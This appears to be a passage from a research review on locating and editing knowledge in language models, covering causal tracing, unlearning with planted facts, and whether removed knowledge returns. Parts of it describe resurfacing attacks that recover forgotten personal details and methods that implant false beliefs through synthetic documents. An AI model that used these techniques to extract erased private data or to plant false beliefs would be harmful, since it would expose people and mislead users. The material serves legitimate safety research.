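They acknowledge that they used only short English prompts about simple relations between two things, and that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. They also note that they tested only a few locating and editing methods, and that the larger of their two models, GPT-J, has only 6 billion weights.

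### Results from newer models

Later studies have mostly asked whether tracing is a good way to choose one layer, or a block of layers, for all edits to a model. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared three ways of choosing. The first was to pick layers at random, and the second was to use the average results of causal tracing on a small sample of edits. For the third, they calculated how the model's errors on the old and new answers would change with each layer's weights, and chose the layer where these two gradients had the largest inner product. The table shows how often the edited model gave the new answer to questions from ZSRE, a standard set.

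| Model | Random layers | Traced layer | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 85% | 97% | 99% |
| Llama 2 7B | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82% | 86% | 95% |

Choosing the edit layer by tracing worked much better than choosing it at random on GPT-2 XL, made almost no difference on Llama 2, and missed most of the available improvement on Gemma 3. On Gemma 3, edits at the traced layer carried over to paraphrases less often than edits at random layers (70% versus 77%), but damaged unrelated answers less. The random results are averages over three layers, so small differences from them mean little.

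Datta and colleagues also edited each fact at every layer to find the best layer for that fact, and compared this with using the best single layer for all facts. On ZSRE, choosing a layer for each fact raised the success rate only from 96.7% to 96.9% for Llama 2, and from 97.6% to almost 100% for Gemma 3. The gain was larger on longer biographical texts, where Gemma 3's score rose from 85% to 93%.

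This helps explain why tracing predicted edit success so poorly in GPT-J. If editing one layer works for nearly every short fact, even knowing exactly where each fact is stored could hardly improve the edits.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, extended the comparison to masked diffusion models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token in two diffusion models, as it did in the left-to-right models Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Edits to the diffusion models succeeded across a broad range of layers. The best range overlapped with the traced site but didn't match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them.

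Other developers still choose layers by tracing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method in *Moir* (2026) edits the six consecutive layers with the largest combined tracing effect, which peaks at layer 4. This can work well even if tracing is an imprecise guide, since many other layers would probably work too. For example, in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to a version of Gemma 3 that handles images as well as text succeeded 95.2% of the time in traced layers and 94.8% of the time in the last three layers. The traced layers had a clearer advantage, 75% to 71%, on a stricter test of how well edits generalised.

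Knowledge more complicated than a short fact may not have a single site to trace. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) examined rules that a model can state as a formula, describe in words or apply to a particular case. In two Qwen models and Llama 3 8B, tracing effects for formulas and descriptions peaked in earlier layers than those for particular cases. An engineer who traced only the formula might therefore choose a poor site for changing how the model applies the rule.

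The site of a change can still matter. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, taught models invented facts by fine-tuning only early, middle or late layers. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 63% of questions that went beyond the training examples when only late layers were trained, compared with 20% for early layers and 82% for all layers. Training late layers also gave higher accuracy on these questions than training early layers in the other four models tested.

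Yet *Moir* places factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B roughly in the early layers. Together, the two results suggest that a developer who used tracing to decide where to train new facts could choose badly. They are compatible because teaching a new fact by fine-tuning differs from recalling an old one.

### Editing random attention heads

Researchers also reason in the opposite direction. They edit a site that seems to hold some behaviour and treat a successful edit as evidence that the behaviour is located there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads.

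Wang and Veitch followed an earlier method for making models more truthful. It trains a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, the method adds a fixed vector to the output of each selected head. The vector points from the head's average activity for false answers towards its average for true ones. Wang and Veitch scored the results for both truthfulness and informativeness, because a model could avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful.

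With this method, the selected heads did far better than 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This is weaker evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads than it looks, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the vectors. A head with a poor probe is likely to get a poor vector, so intervening there may fail because of the vector rather than the location.

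Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible intervention at each set of heads. They trained the model on pairs of true and false answers and allowed only a restricted change to the vector $r$ that leaves the attention part of a layer:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + \langle a, o \rangle\, W b$$

The vector $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and the matrix $W$ writes those outputs into the residual stream. Training finds $a$, which sets how strongly the intervention responds to a given input, and $b$, which sets what it adds. Wang and Veitch confine the intervention to chosen heads by setting $b$ to zero for all the others.

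Optimised interventions at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning all the heads, but interventions at random heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then optimised interventions at 24 randomly chosen single heads. Five matched full fine-tuning, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

The other 19 single heads did not match full fine-tuning, so the site still made some difference. Success at a random head is also less surprising because the intervention writes only through that head, via $b$, but reads from all 32 heads in the layer, via $a$.

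Wang and Veitch tested one fairly old model and one broad behaviour, and located the behaviour with probes instead of causal tracing. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by comparing the probabilities of ready-made answers. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit at a suspected site is, on its own, weak evidence that the behaviour is located there.

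### How an edit can work in the wrong place

An override can succeed far from the stored fact, but it can later fail. Suppose a model has ten layers, and each adds 1 point to the score for "France" when a prompt asks where Paris is. An engineer edits layer 7 so that it also adds 15 points to the score for "Italy", and the model now answers "Italy". Later, training on an unrelated task happens to halve the effect of the edit. "Italy" then gets only 7.5 points against 10 for "France", so the model answers "France" again.

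| Stage | Score for "Italy" | Score for "France" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0 | 10 | France |
| After the edit | 15 | 10 | Italy |
| After further training | 7.5 | 10 | France |

The edit succeeds because its strength of 15 exceeds the original contributions' total of 10. All ten of those contributions are still there, so the true answer returns once training weakens the edit by more than a third, even if the training teaches the model nothing about Paris.

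Tracing wouldn't help the engineer make this edit, even if the fact were concentrated in one place. Suppose layer 3 adds 5.5 points to "France" and the other nine layers add 0.5 each. Tracing should point clearly to layer 3, but the edit at layer 7 still wins, 15 points to 10. This is consistent with the results for the 74 GPT-J facts whose tracing effects were concentrated. An edit at layer 7 could also subtract 15 points from "France", which would pass the Fact Erasure test without removing any of the original contributions.

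The location would matter if the engineer tried to remove the layers' contributions instead of outweighing them. Deleting layer 3's contribution would remove 5.5 of the 10 points, while deleting layer 7's would remove only 0.5. An edit that outweighs a fact can therefore work in many places, even if removing the fact works in only a few.

In real models, later layers also respond to what earlier ones add. *The Anatomy of an Edit* compares successful edits with failed ones and reports that attention in the middle-to-late layers contributes most to promoting the new answer, which fits what Holmov and colleagues found for ROME. An edit probably has to enter the residual stream early enough for this attention to read it, which would still leave many layers where an edit could work.

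The example also assumes that further training weakens the edit but not the original contributions. Training could instead weaken both, or strengthen the edit, so researchers have to measure whether a real edit lasts.

### Targeting the layers that look facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agreed that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argued that a better way of locating facts can still help. Their two-stage account of factual recall resembles Meng and colleagues'. In the lookup stage, MLP layers add a fact about the subject to the residual stream, and in the extraction stage, later attention heads and MLP layers turn it into an answer.

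Causal tracing measures only the effect on the final answer, so Guo and colleagues expected it to favour the extraction stage. An edit there could stop the model from extracting the fact for one kind of question but leave the fact in the stream, where the model could still use it to answer other questions. Editing the lookup stage should prevent the fact from entering the stream.

They tested this on Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, using a set of 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to identify an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma 7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup stage.

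CounterFact has too many different answers for this kind of probe, so for its facts Guo and colleagues first identified the components that directly affected the final answer. They then looked for the MLP layers that contributed most through those components.

Each edit fine-tuned only the chosen parts of the model. The parts chosen by causal tracing, by the lookup analysis and at random contained equal numbers of weights. The goal of one experiment was to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often the edited models still gave the right sport, so lower is better.

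| Parts trained | Original question format | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20% | 85% |
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11% |
| All MLP layers | 0% | 28% |
| Whole model | 0% | 20% |

The edits guided by causal tracing seemed fairly successful until the question format changed. Training the whole model lowered accuracy to about 25%, the level of random guessing among four sports. Lookup editing lowered it further, but the larger difference is between causal tracing and everything else in the table.

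Guo and colleagues then tested relearning. They edited models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with the wrong sport, retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes, and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the true sports in the other half after lookup edits, compared with as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing.

These percentages don't directly measure how much knowledge survived. There are only three sports, so a model that had lost both the edit and the original fact could still guess right about a third of the time. Some of the 63% may therefore be lucky guesses. The 20% is lower than guessing would produce, which suggests that many of the lookup edits were still pushing the model towards the wrong sport.

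The advantage in relearning appeared only in this task:

- *Editing a whole sport.* When the edits changed every athlete in one sport to golf, models recovered all the lost answers whichever parts had been trained. This is a poor test of hidden knowledge, since a model that relearns that half of these athletes play basketball can reasonably infer that the others do too.
- *CounterFact.* No method led to more than 7% recovery. The lookup edits were the most or second most resistant, but the differences were small.
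- *Other ways of choosing what to train.* Even in the successful athlete task, Guo and colleagues describe training the whole model, all the MLP layers or random parts as "competitive" with lookup editing.

Choosing a site by causal tracing made the edits easier to reverse, but given the last point, it is much less clear that choosing the lookup layers made them more durable than not trying to locate the facts. The evidence for lookup editing is stronger when the question format changes. After the athlete edits, the model chose the new answer in a multiple-choice question more than 40 percentage points more often with lookup editing than with any alternative. Lookup editing also did best on multiple-choice questions about CounterFact.

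Guo and colleagues also used probes to look inside the edited models. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes on early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly. After lookup edits, the probes identified it less often than with any other approach. This fits the two-stage account, but the test somewhat favours lookup editing because the researchers had used similar probes to choose the layers for it. The relearning and multiple-choice tests don't have this problem.

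It is also uncertain whether causal tracing failed because it found the extraction stage. On Gemma 2 9B, it also highlighted some of the lookup layers. In one analysis of CounterFact edits, the components it selected included 36% of the weights in the lookup stage and 30% of those in the extraction stage. The results of attribution patching, a faster approximation of causal tracing, fit this explanation better, since the components it selected included 60% of the weights in the extraction MLP layers and 9% of those in the lookup stage.

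### Success and durability can depend on different sites

The GPT-J and athlete results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Hase and colleagues scored each edit immediately, so an override counted as a complete success. Guo and colleagues tested whether the original fact would return. The edit's location can make almost no difference to immediate success but a large difference to whether the fact returns. In the invented model, for example, layers 3 and 7 are equally good places to outweigh "France", but not to remove it.

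Neither Datta and colleagues nor Wang and Veitch retrained their edited models to see whether the original behaviour returned, so their experiments also do not show how durable the edits are. An optimised intervention at a random head might last as long as one at a selected head, or fade much sooner.

All these experiments also lack an independent record of where training stored the knowledge. Tracing, probes and path analysis each estimate the location, and their estimates can disagree. When the traced location fails to predict a successful edit, the true storage location may be irrelevant to the edit, or tracing may have found the wrong location. To tell which is true, researchers need models in which they know in advance which weights hold the fact.

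## Storing knowledge in chosen weights and then removing it

An edit can fail because researchers targeted the wrong weights. They can rule this out by choosing where the knowledge is stored. They pick a small set of weights, freeze all the others and train the model on something it has never seen. Only the chosen weights can change, so the researchers know exactly where training stored the new knowledge. Editing only those weights shows how well an edit works when the knowledge has been located perfectly.

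### Searching for a planted sentence

Researchers first used planting to grade localization methods. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) planted 156 sentences in language models trained on older text. The sentences were about things that became well known in 2021, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they made a fresh copy of the model, picked 1% or 0.1% of its value vectors at random, and trained only those vectors until the model could recite the sentence. A value vector is what one neuron in an MLP layer adds to the residual stream when it is active, so choosing value vectors amounts to choosing neurons. The researchers then tried five methods of finding the chosen neurons and scored each method by recall, the share of those neurons that it found.

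The best method, Hard Concrete, learns which neurons it can switch off while the model still recites the sentence. When the sentence was planted in 0.1% of the neurons and the method could select 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of the four models, compared with the 0.5% that random selection would find. But it selected five times as many neurons as there were to find, so at 80% recall only 16% of its selections were correct. Some of the neurons it missed may also have played no part in storing the sentence, since, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, training may not have used every vector they made available.

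Chang and colleagues then tested passages that models had memorised in ordinary training. In Pythia 6.9B, they used Hard Concrete to link 0.5% of neurons to a passage, then switched those neurons off. The model's accuracy on that passage fell by 58 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points when they switched off random neurons. Its accuracy on other memorised passages fell by 15 points. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons linked to one postal address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses. The researchers could not tell whether Hard Concrete was imprecise or whether the model uses the same neurons for related passages.

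Switching neurons off is a crude form of deletion, and its effect clearly depends on which neurons the experimenter picks. Most unlearning methods instead retrain the model to stop giving an answer, and the choice of weights seems to matter much less for these methods.

### Unlearning in the right and the wrong weights

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) began *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* with the usual case, in which nobody knows which weights store the knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then tried to make the models forget 400 of them (the forget set). They used three localization methods, each of which selected 10% of the value vectors for retraining. Activations selects the vectors that contribute most when the model gives the answers. MemFlex and WAGLE use gradients to estimate which weights matter for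 the forget set and can change without much harm to the knowledge the model should keep.

To measure what a model still knew, Lee and colleagues used extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model has to see before it can complete the rest:

$$\text{extraction strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{tokens the model has to see}}{\text{tokens in the answer}}$$

A model that can finish a ten-token answer after seeing four tokens scores 0.6. Good unlearning lowers the score on the forget set and keeps it high on the retain set. These goals conflict, so a method can look good or bad depending on when the experimenter stops. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the original and edited weights in 21 proportions, plotted forgetting against retention, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means a better trade-off.

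| How the vectors were chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

Random vectors did best on both models. On Llama, their lead over WAGLE is too small to mean much, and WAGLE did slightly better on this measure in two of three follow-up tests, though it always did worse on a second measure. It is safer to conclude that locating the knowledge didn't help than that random choice is better.

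This could still be the fault of the localization methods, so Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with planted facts:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set, with all its weights free to change. This model had never seen the facts to be forgotten, so it showed what perfect unlearning would look like.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only these on the forget set.
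3. From that starting point, they unlearned the forget set in two ways. One changed only the true vectors, and the other changed only a different random 10%.

They did this with four unlearning objectives. WGA and NPO lower the probability of the forgotten answers, DPO trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know", and RMU scrambles the model's internal vectors when a forgotten topic comes up. The table shows the area under the curve, averaged over five repetitions.

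| Objective | Llama, true region | Llama, random region | OLMo, true region | OLMo, random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Across both measures, the true region scored higher in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would produce, and all the p-values were above 0.3. Five repetitions can't prove that the two regions are equally good, but the average areas never differed by more than 0.007, so any advantage is probably too small to be useful. A smaller test with synthetic personal records gave 0.482 for the true region and 0.473 for a random one (p = 0.44).

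The second measure compares the edited model, once it has lost 5% of its general usefulness, with a model that was never trained on the forget set. A score of zero would mean no detectable difference. The averages ranged from about −9 to −14, so unlearning was far from perfect in both regions.

These objectives mostly reward changes in the model's outputs, so they may fail to take advantage of knowing the right weights. Lee and colleagues tested this on Llama by training the chosen vectors to make every MLP layer's output match the same layer's output in the model that had never seen the facts. Training the random region achieved this about as well as training the true one.

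That is possible because an MLP layer's output is a sum over all its value vectors, so changing one vector can cancel another's contribution. The output then looks the same as if the planted vector had been cleared.

In the random condition, the researchers froze the planted vectors after the model had learned the facts, so every successful edit overrode the stored facts rather than erasing them. The edits to the true region may also have been overrides. In Llama 3.1 8B, 10% of the value vectors comes to roughly 190 million weights, and they held 400 answers, which left ample capacity to suppress the answers without undoing what training had stored. Lee and colleagues didn't retrain their edited models, so their experiment doesn't show whether edits to the true region last longer.

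### LACUNA and localization precision

LACUNA, a testbed released in July 2026, adds a retraining test. Its developers planted the email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers of invented people in two models, OLMo 2 1B (1 billion weights) and OLMo 3 7B (7 billion). Each group of people had its own mask, a random 5% of the model's individual weights, and no two masks overlapped. As the developers continued the models' pretraining, ordinary text could change any weight, but a person's details could change only the weights in their group's mask. Masks of 1% or 2% were too small for the models to memorise the details reliably.

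Because the masks are known, the developers could measure *localization precision*, which is how well the changes made by an unlearning method pick out the planted weights. They gave every weight a score for how much it changed, or for how far the change reversed the original learning. Precision is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from outside the mask:

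$$\text{precision} = P(s_{\text{planted}} > s_{\text{other}})$$

Ties count as half. For example, if two planted weights score 0.9 and 0.2 and three others score 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the planted weight scores higher in five of the six pairs, so precision is 0.83. A method that ignores the mask would get about 0.5.

The developers tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit and MemFlex restrict their changes to parts of the model that seem relevant, while SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, can change any weight. They compared these with OracleGrad, which they told where the planted weights were and allowed to change only those. OracleGrad uses a simple objective called Gradient Difference:

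$$\text{loss} = \alpha L_{\text{retain}} - \gamma L_{\text{forget}}$$

Each $L$ is the model's error on one set of examples, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between these errors. Lowering the total makes the model more likely to produce the retained details and less likely to produce the forgotten ones. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1B model. The middle columns give the share of the correct details' tokens that the model still reproduced.

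| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Localization precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

OracleGrad's precision is high almost by definition, because it could only change weights inside the mask. The other methods' low scores are more informative, especially since the developers scored the weights in whichever way suited each method best. SimNPO removed most of the addresses it was meant to forget, but the location of its changes was almost unrelated to where those addresses were stored.

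This was a hard test for AlphaEdit because each update changes a whole matrix at once, so it can hardly single out individual weights scattered at random through the model. The developers had also planted the details throughout the model, but they edited the early-to-middle layers that earlier work had recommended and didn't run causal tracing. The result shows that the layers AlphaEdit usually edits don't match where this kind of planted knowledge is stored, but it doesn't show that causal tracing would have failed to find it.

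It also doesn't conflict with the high recall that Chang and colleagues reported. They tested whether a search could find the neurons that held a single sentence, whereas precision in LACUNA depends on which weights an unlearning method changed. None of the five search methods they tested was tried on LACUNA.

The retraining test was a *resurfacing attack*. The developers fine-tuned each edited model on the personal details of other invented people, then prompted it 200 times for the details of each of the 100 people it was supposed to have forgotten. They counted a person as leaked if the right detail appeared even once. In the email test, the models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of the forget set, the SimNPO model leaked less, and the OracleGrad model leaked the least. The developers took this as a sign that precise edits erase knowledge, while imprecise ones only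 hide it.

The other fields support this less well. SimNPO and OracleGrad were equally resistant for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, even though SimNPO's precision was still close to chance. MemFlex leaked heavily in the email test but leaked no phone numbers from the 7B model. Overall, the 7B model leaked much less than the 1B model. Larger models may be harder to attack, or the attack, which retrained only small additions to the last two layers, may have been too weak for them.

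### Why the two results differ

The simplest explanation for the studies' conflicting results is that they measured different things. Lee and colleagues measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention immediately after unlearning, when overriding knowledge can look as good as erasing it. LACUNA also measured whether the knowledge came back. Knowing which weights hold the knowledge could be useless for improving the immediate trade-off but valuable for preventing the knowledge from returning. Similarly, the location of an edit made little difference to its immediate success in GPT-J but more difference to relearning in the athlete experiments.

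This explanation is incomplete, because OracleGrad also did well immediately after unlearning. In the email task on the 7B model, it lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 1.5 points, while SimNPO lowered it by 28.8. If the true region gave no better trade-off in Lee's experiment, OracleGrad's advantage needs another explanation.

Part of the explanation may be where each study stored the facts to be kept. Lee and colleagues taught their models the retain set while all the weights could change, so the vectors that later held the forget set also held some of the retain set. Confining the edit to those vectors therefore didn't protect the retain set. In LACUNA, the two sets had separate masks, so OracleGrad could not alter the weights in which the retained details had been planted. LACUNA's two sets also always contained different kinds of detail, such as email addresses to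 forget and phone numbers to keep, which should make them easier to separate. Natural knowledge probably resembles Lee's setup more than LACUNA's in both respects.

The two studies also differed in granularity. Lee and colleagues planted facts in whole value vectors in the MLP layers, while LACUNA's masks consist of single weights in both attention and MLP layers. It is hard to say in which direction this difference affects the results, because neighbouring value vectors can easily compensate for one another, and so can neighbouring weights within a matrix.

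A larger problem is that LACUNA has no proper control for OracleGrad. The developers didn't test Gradient Difference on a random mask of the same size or on the whole model. OracleGrad therefore differed from SimNPO in its objective, in how many weights it could change and in which weights they were, and any of these differences could explain its results. Restricting an edit to any 5% of the weights might protect general knowledge, and Gradient Difference might suit these data better. Lee and colleagues did include a proper control, and it removed the apparent advantage of knowing the location, though only for the outcomes they measured.

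The methods also differed in how much they had removed before the retraining test. In the 1B model, SimNPO still reproduced 17.7% of the email tokens it was meant to forget, compared with 1.6% for OracleGrad. The gaps were smaller for phone numbers (1.7% for SimNPO and 6.3% for OracleGrad) and driver's licences (0.9% and 0.1%), the two fields in which the methods resisted the attack equally well. This pattern suggests that some of OracleGrad's advantage in the email test came from more thorough forgetting beforehand. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since the developers describe MemFlex as highly susceptible in the email test, and in the 7B model MemFlex had matched OracleGrad's 1.6% before the attack.

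*Storage Is Not Strategy*, published in September 2026, partly fills the gap. Its experiments on LACUNA kept Gradient Difference as the objective and varied how the weights to edit were chosen. The best choice depended on the kind of personal detail. In a separate experiment, the researchers could accurately identify a planted site, but this didn't tell them which intervention would work better. They conclude that the location of knowledge is informative but not enough on its own to decide where to edit. This conclusion is closer to Lee's result than to the LACUNA developers' interpretation of their own results, though it doesn't establish whether precise edits are harder to reverse.

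### When the choice of weights does matter

In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (2024), Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues ran the kind of control that LACUNA lacks, using image classifiers. They tried to make an ordinarily trained classifier forget some of its training images. They selected 16% of the weights, reset them, and retrained them on the remaining images. For each selection, they also built a random mask with the same structure and the same number of weights in every layer.

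Ideally, the classifier would match one trained from scratch without the forgotten images. With the researchers' own localization method, accuracy on those images ended up 2.9 percentage points too high, compared with 8.6 points for the matching random mask. Two older localization methods also beat their random counterparts by about 5 points. However, the selected masks reduced accuracy on new images by 0.7 to 1.6 points more than the random ones did. Lee and colleagues would want to see the whole trade-off curve before deciding which masks are better.

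Still, a gap of 5 points or more is much larger than anything in Lee's planted experiment. Image classifiers differ from language models in many ways, but the method of unlearning is a likely reason for the difference. Resetting a weight destroys whatever it held, so it matters whether that weight held the target. Chang and colleagues found the same when they switched neurons off. The objectives in Lee's experiment instead adjust the weights until the model behaves differently, and many sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Choosing the right location may therefore help only when the edit removes what is stored there. If so, a developer gains little from locating hazardous knowledge before applying an ordinary unlearning objective.

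### Planted and natural knowledge

Planting knowledge in chosen weights removes doubt about where it is, but the knowledge may not be stored as it would have been naturally. The same may be true of the fear memory that Han's group steered into chosen neurons.

In ordinary training, a model meets an important fact many times, in different wordings and alongside related facts, and any weight can change each time. The model may end up with several working copies of the fact. A planted fact has no copy outside its mask, because the experimenter froze all the other weights or blocked the relevant updates to them. This makes planted facts a favourable test case for removing knowledge by editing the weights that store it. If knowing the true weights doesn't help remove a planted fact, it is unlikely to help with natural knowledge, which may also be stored elsewhere. A success with planted facts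 is weaker evidence than a failure, since it may depend on the lack of other copies. Developers could try to create the same conditions on purpose by confining hazardous knowledge to removable weights during training.

The harm done by removing knowledge also depends on its content. No other knowledge in a model depends on an invented person's email address, so removing the address should do little harm. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen overlaps with ordinary biology, so removing it is more likely to damage other knowledge. The damage to neighbouring addresses in GPT-2 XL suggests that even simple memorised text can share neurons with similar text.

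Planting knowledge may also make some tasks harder than they would naturally be. LACUNA's models memorised less under the masks than in unrestricted training, so the assigned weights were evidently not where the models would have learned most easily. Randomly scattered weights also have no structure that a localization method could use. If models normally look up facts about a subject in a particular range of MLP layers, as Guo and colleagues argue, a method designed to find those layers could do better on natural facts than on planted ones.

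The planted weights depend on the rest of the model to produce an answer. In Lee's experiment, the frozen parts of the model still had to recognise the author's name, activate the planted vectors and turn the result into words. Editing any of these parts might also stop the model from giving the answer.

### An experiment that would settle the dispute

The main disagreement is whether an edit to the true weights lasts longer than an equally effective edit elsewhere. The materials already exist, and the experiment would need to change only the location:

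1. Plant the forget set in a known mask. In one version, store the retain set in a separate mask, as in LACUNA, and in another let it spread through the whole model, as in Lee's experiment.
2. Unlearn with a single objective in the true mask, in several random masks with the same number of weights in every matrix, and in the whole model. Repeat this with other objectives, including one that resets the weights.
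3. Stop each run at the same level of forgetting and discard any that have damaged the retain set more than the others.
4. Retrain all the edited models in the same way, first on unrelated data and then on half of the forgotten facts, and test them on the other half. Give the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts, to show how many answers come from guessing.

If the true mask leaked less than the random masks, that would strongly support precise removal, at least for planted knowledge. Masks that overlap with the true one by a quarter or a half would then show how precise an edit has to be, since no existing method is likely to find every weight that stores the knowledge. If all the masks leaked equally, OracleGrad's advantage must have come from its objective or the size of its mask, and better localization would do little to make edits last.

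Natural knowledge has no true mask to test, but researchers could compare the weights chosen by a localization method with matched random weights, as Torkzadehmahani and colleagues did, and then retrain both models. A method that consistently beat its random control after retraining would be worth using even if nobody could confirm that it had found where the knowledge was stored.

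## Whether edited or removed knowledge comes back

Knowledge that has disappeared from a model's answers can return when someone rephrases the question, trains the model further or compresses it. Researchers have tests for each of these, and they can also inspect the weights directly. Most of the tests use knowledge that models learned in ordinary training, so nobody knows exactly which weights hold it.

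### Asking a different question

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested edited models by adding one word, "not", to the prompt. They made 2,000 edits with each of nine locate-then-edit methods. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The researchers then gave the model "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and checked whether it continued with "English". They also edited the model with the negated sentence and tested it with the plain one. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the target word on CounterFact edits.

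| Sentence used for the edit | Prompt used for the test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "... is English" | "... is" | 98% | 96% |
| "... is English" | "... is not" | 69% | 73% |
| "... is not English" | "... is not" | 98% | 96% |
| "... is not English" | "... is" | 82% | 83% |

After an edit stating that Darrieux's language is not English, the model usually answered that it is English. This happens because the editing methods store the change under a key taken from the last token of the subject. A left-to-right model processes "Darrieux" before it reaches "is" or "is not", so the edit adds the same vector in both cases.

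Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the methods as collapsing on all four datasets. On one of them, Wiki-CounterFact, the edited Llama model continued the negated prompt with the target word only 4% to 8% of the time, although the edits also worked less often there. Language models can mishandle "not" without any editing, and the main results include no unedited model for comparison. The edits made with negated sentences are better evidence because their test prompts contain no negation.

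In a second test, the edited model had to classify the new fact as true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 7B produced the new CounterFact answer 93% of the time but classified the same facts correctly only 37% of the time, below the 50% or so expected from guessing. The low score suggests that the model often still relied on the old fact, though a general tendency to answer "false" could have the same effect.

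Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether edits could correct a model's wrong answers to ordinary questions, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" They compiled 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering sets into a collection called QAEdit, then edited Llama 2 7B separately for each question it got wrong. After editing, the model answered an average of 38.5% of these questions correctly across six editing methods, compared with about 96% on the usual tests.

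Most of the gap came from how the usual tests score answers. They use *teacher forcing*, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer in place of its own. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model begins with "Pablo", the test replaces "Pablo" with "Horacio" and then checks whether the model continues with "Coppola". The model can therefore get partial credit for an answer it would not have given. The tests also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hides any later errors.

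Realistic scoring also lowered the results on older datasets. The average success rate on CounterFact fell from 97% to 56%, so the new questions were not the main cause of the lower scores. Located edits did better than average. On Llama 3 8B, ROME succeeded on 88% of CounterFact edits and 69% of QAEdit questions. But when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate across methods fell to about 10%. The model had answered all the QAEdit questions wrongly before editing, so these failures show that the edits often failed to make the model give the new answer, not that it had recovered something an edit removed.

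### Whether a model acts on an implanted fact

A model could pass all these tests and still treat the new fact as an isolated phrase. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore measured "belief depth", the extent to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. If a model really believes that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it should use the higher figure when it writes code for a smart oven. The false temperature should also affect its estimate of a bakery's oven maintenance costs.

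The researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They compared AlphaEdit with fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented the false fact as true. They added an equal number of ordinary web pages to these documents so that the model wouldn't bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

AlphaEdit did poorly on almost every test. The models trained on documents usually applied the false fact in related tasks. They also kept to it when told to reason from first principles and when another model argued with them for four turns. The exceptions were false facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

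The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it was designed for short statements. Each false fact came with several paragraphs of supporting detail, which the researchers had to break into separate one-sentence edits. Using more rewordings of each sentence didn't consistently help. The result is good evidence that AlphaEdit can't implant a complicated story, but weaker evidence about single facts.

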